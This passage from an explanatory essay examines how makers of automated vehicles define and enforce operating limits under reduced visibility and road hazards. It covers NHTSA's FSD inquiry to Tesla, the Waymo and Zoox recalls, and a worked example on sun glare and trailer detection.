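Asking for detection and classification separately is useful, because a car can detect an object and then mishandle its label, as the Tempe car did. But a maximum distance describes only the system's best run. If FSD detected a car at 150 metres in one of 20 runs and at 40 metres in the rest, its maximum would be 150 metres. To draw a boundary, NHTSA would need the distance by which FSD detects a specified object in, say, 99% of runs. The request doesn't specify an object, so the answer could be the distance for a large truck, even if the distance for a motorcycle is much shorter.

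Under another request, Tesla must sort reduced-visibility conditions into those that FSD recognises and keeps driving in, those that it recognises and responds to by handing over control, and those that it can't recognise. The unrecognised conditions that also impair detection are the ones in A but not in W. However, Tesla can list only those it has discovered, so a short list could result from either a capable system or too little testing.

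For conditions in which FSD hands over, NHTSA wants the time from when the obstruction comes into view until FSD recognises it, and the times from recognition to the alert and to the handover. These times and the car's speed give the distance left for the driver to act. If a fog bank comes into view 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the alert follows six seconds later, the driver has 80 metres left before the fog.

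NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It requests counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false alarms. Such trade-offs are hard to avoid when bad conditions are rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1% of driving time, and a monitor warns during 95% of that time and 2% of the rest. Only 32% of its warnings are then correct, and drivers may learn to ignore them. If engineers raise the warning threshold so that those rates fall to 80% and 0.5%, 62% of warnings are correct, but the monitor misses dangerous conditions four times as often.

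For every crash, Tesla has to state which software was running and whether its "direct photon-counting" would have improved detection. Tesla claimed in April 2025 that this method eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Rerunning the recorded sensor data from each crash with and without the method would test that claim directly, provided the cars saved the raw data. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so the figures cannot show how many miles FSD drove in fog or towards a low sun.

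Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. No public account of it seems to have appeared by early October, nor has a recall or a closing report. The investigation was still open on 6 October, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Even if Tesla has supplied the detection distances, they may not become public. In a separate NHTSA inquiry into its Cybercab robotaxi, Tesla asked the agency to keep its whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

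### Freeways, fire scenes and closing times

Waymo's construction-zone recall is a recent case of limits that had to be redrawn. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, according to its filing with NHTSA, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into active construction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one passenger said his car was doing 70 mph in the construction lane.

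The April measures may have rested on too narrow a description of the failure. Better information about road closures helps when a car lacks that information, but it may not help when the car prioritizes avoiding other hazards, which Waymo names as a possible cause of the May failures. However, Waymo did not state whether the May closures were also planned in advance, so the measures may instead have failed at their original purpose.

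The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and addressed the root causes. Waymo could set this wider limit without a theory about cones, signs or priorities, because it only had to know which roads were freeways. But the limit interrupted freeway service in the Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix and San Francisco Bay areas, and Waymo began to return to those freeways only on 25 June, 37 days later. The limit also left out ordinary streets, where the same software might still enter a closed lane. Lower speeds there make the consequences less severe, which is a reason to accept the risk but not evidence that the failure happens only on freeways.

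Zoox set the limits of its recall after a single event. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the scene in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The report's cause field is blank, and the report doesn't specify how heavy the smoke must be to trigger the failure. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the result as the car entering "an area of low visibility".

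Before the software update was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fire scenes. This restriction covers different conditions from the defect, because smoke from a distant wildfire can drift across a road with no fire engine nearby, and a fire scene can be free of smoke. It was a reasonable stopgap for a fleet of 105 cars, since the one known failure happened at a fire scene and the software update followed on 15 July. But one event isn't enough to determine whether the car also fails in dust or steam, and a repair trained on smoke alone might not fix any failures in those conditions.

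Tesla limits the hours its robotaxis run. When the Austin service opened in June 2025, it ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m. in all its markets and then, in October 2026, to 11 p.m. in Austin. Potter reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main problem left to solve was avoiding pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

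If this is the reason for the closing time, the limit fits the failure poorly. The sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m. in early October, so the cars still drive for nearly four hours after sunset. In early December, when the sun sets at about 5:30, they would drive for five and a half hours after it. A closing time reduces the hours in which a car can meet a grey kitten, but it doesn't exclude the conditions in which the car might miss one. Tesla could exclude those conditions with a limit tied to sunset or to measured street lighting, but it would lose most of its evening service.

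"Pets" may also be too narrow. If the camera records too little contrast to separate a grey kitten from the road, it should have the same trouble with a grey bag or stone of the same size. A person in grey is much larger and may be easier to detect, but only tests can show how much easier. Potter writes that NHTSA's visibility investigation overlaps directly with the problem Musk described. But NHTSA's information request covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and it lists general darkness as a condition that headlights may clear, so a recall based on that definition could leave out the failure to detect kittens.

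### Excluding conditions in advance or detecting them on the road

A maker can act on an envelope by keeping cars out of the conditions or by having each car detect them and respond. Keeping cars out requires a boundary defined by quantities the maker can know before the trip, while detection requires one defined by quantities the car itself can measure early enough to act.

| Condition for the invented car | Known before the trip? | Measurable by the car while driving? |
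|---|---|---|
| Sun offset | Yes, from the route and the time | Yes |
| Fog or smoke | Roughly, from forecasts and reports | Yes, though perhaps only close up |
| Dust on the lens | Only at the last inspection | Partly, from haze in the image |
| Contrast of the next trailer | No | Only after it has found the trailer |

The last row is a problem for both methods. To set a limit on the sun offset alone, the maker has to decide which trailers the limit should cover. A limit of 15° covers both the dark and the pale trailer from the earlier glare calculation, but no limit can cover the trailer at 9,000 cd/m², which the car misses at every offset.

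A restriction set in advance also needs a margin for forecast errors. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo told NHTSA that on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction has to cover many roads that stay dry, because nobody can predict exactly which ones will flood. NHTSA accepted the restriction only as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

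Detecting a condition on the road helps only if the car then responds correctly, and the car at the flood did not. The car must also be able to respond from where it is. A supervised car can alert its driver if there is time, while a driverless one has to slow down, stop or leave the road, and stopping inside thick smoke may block a fire engine.

A car can't tell that it has missed a trailer, but it can estimate whether it would be able to see one. In the invented example, the pale trailer falls below the detector's threshold when veiling glare exceeds about 5,300 cd/m², so the car could slow down whenever it measures more glare than that, whatever is ahead. With the dirty windscreen from the same calculation, it would slow down at offsets below 30°, while a fixed limit of 15° would let it drive on between 15° and 30°. The camera has to distinguish glare from a bright sky, perhaps by checking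 how dark the shadows in the image look, and an error in the glare estimate would change when the car slows down.

This kind of monitor can't detect in advance that a bend will turn the car towards the sun. The offset can fall from 60° to 5° within a few seconds, and a trailer may already be crossing beyond the bend. That moment can be predicted from the route and the time before the trip begins, so the invented maker would do best to combine a fixed limit on roads that face the sun with a monitor for dust and haze. The car would still fail to detect the trailer at 9,000 cd/m², which only a better detector can fix.
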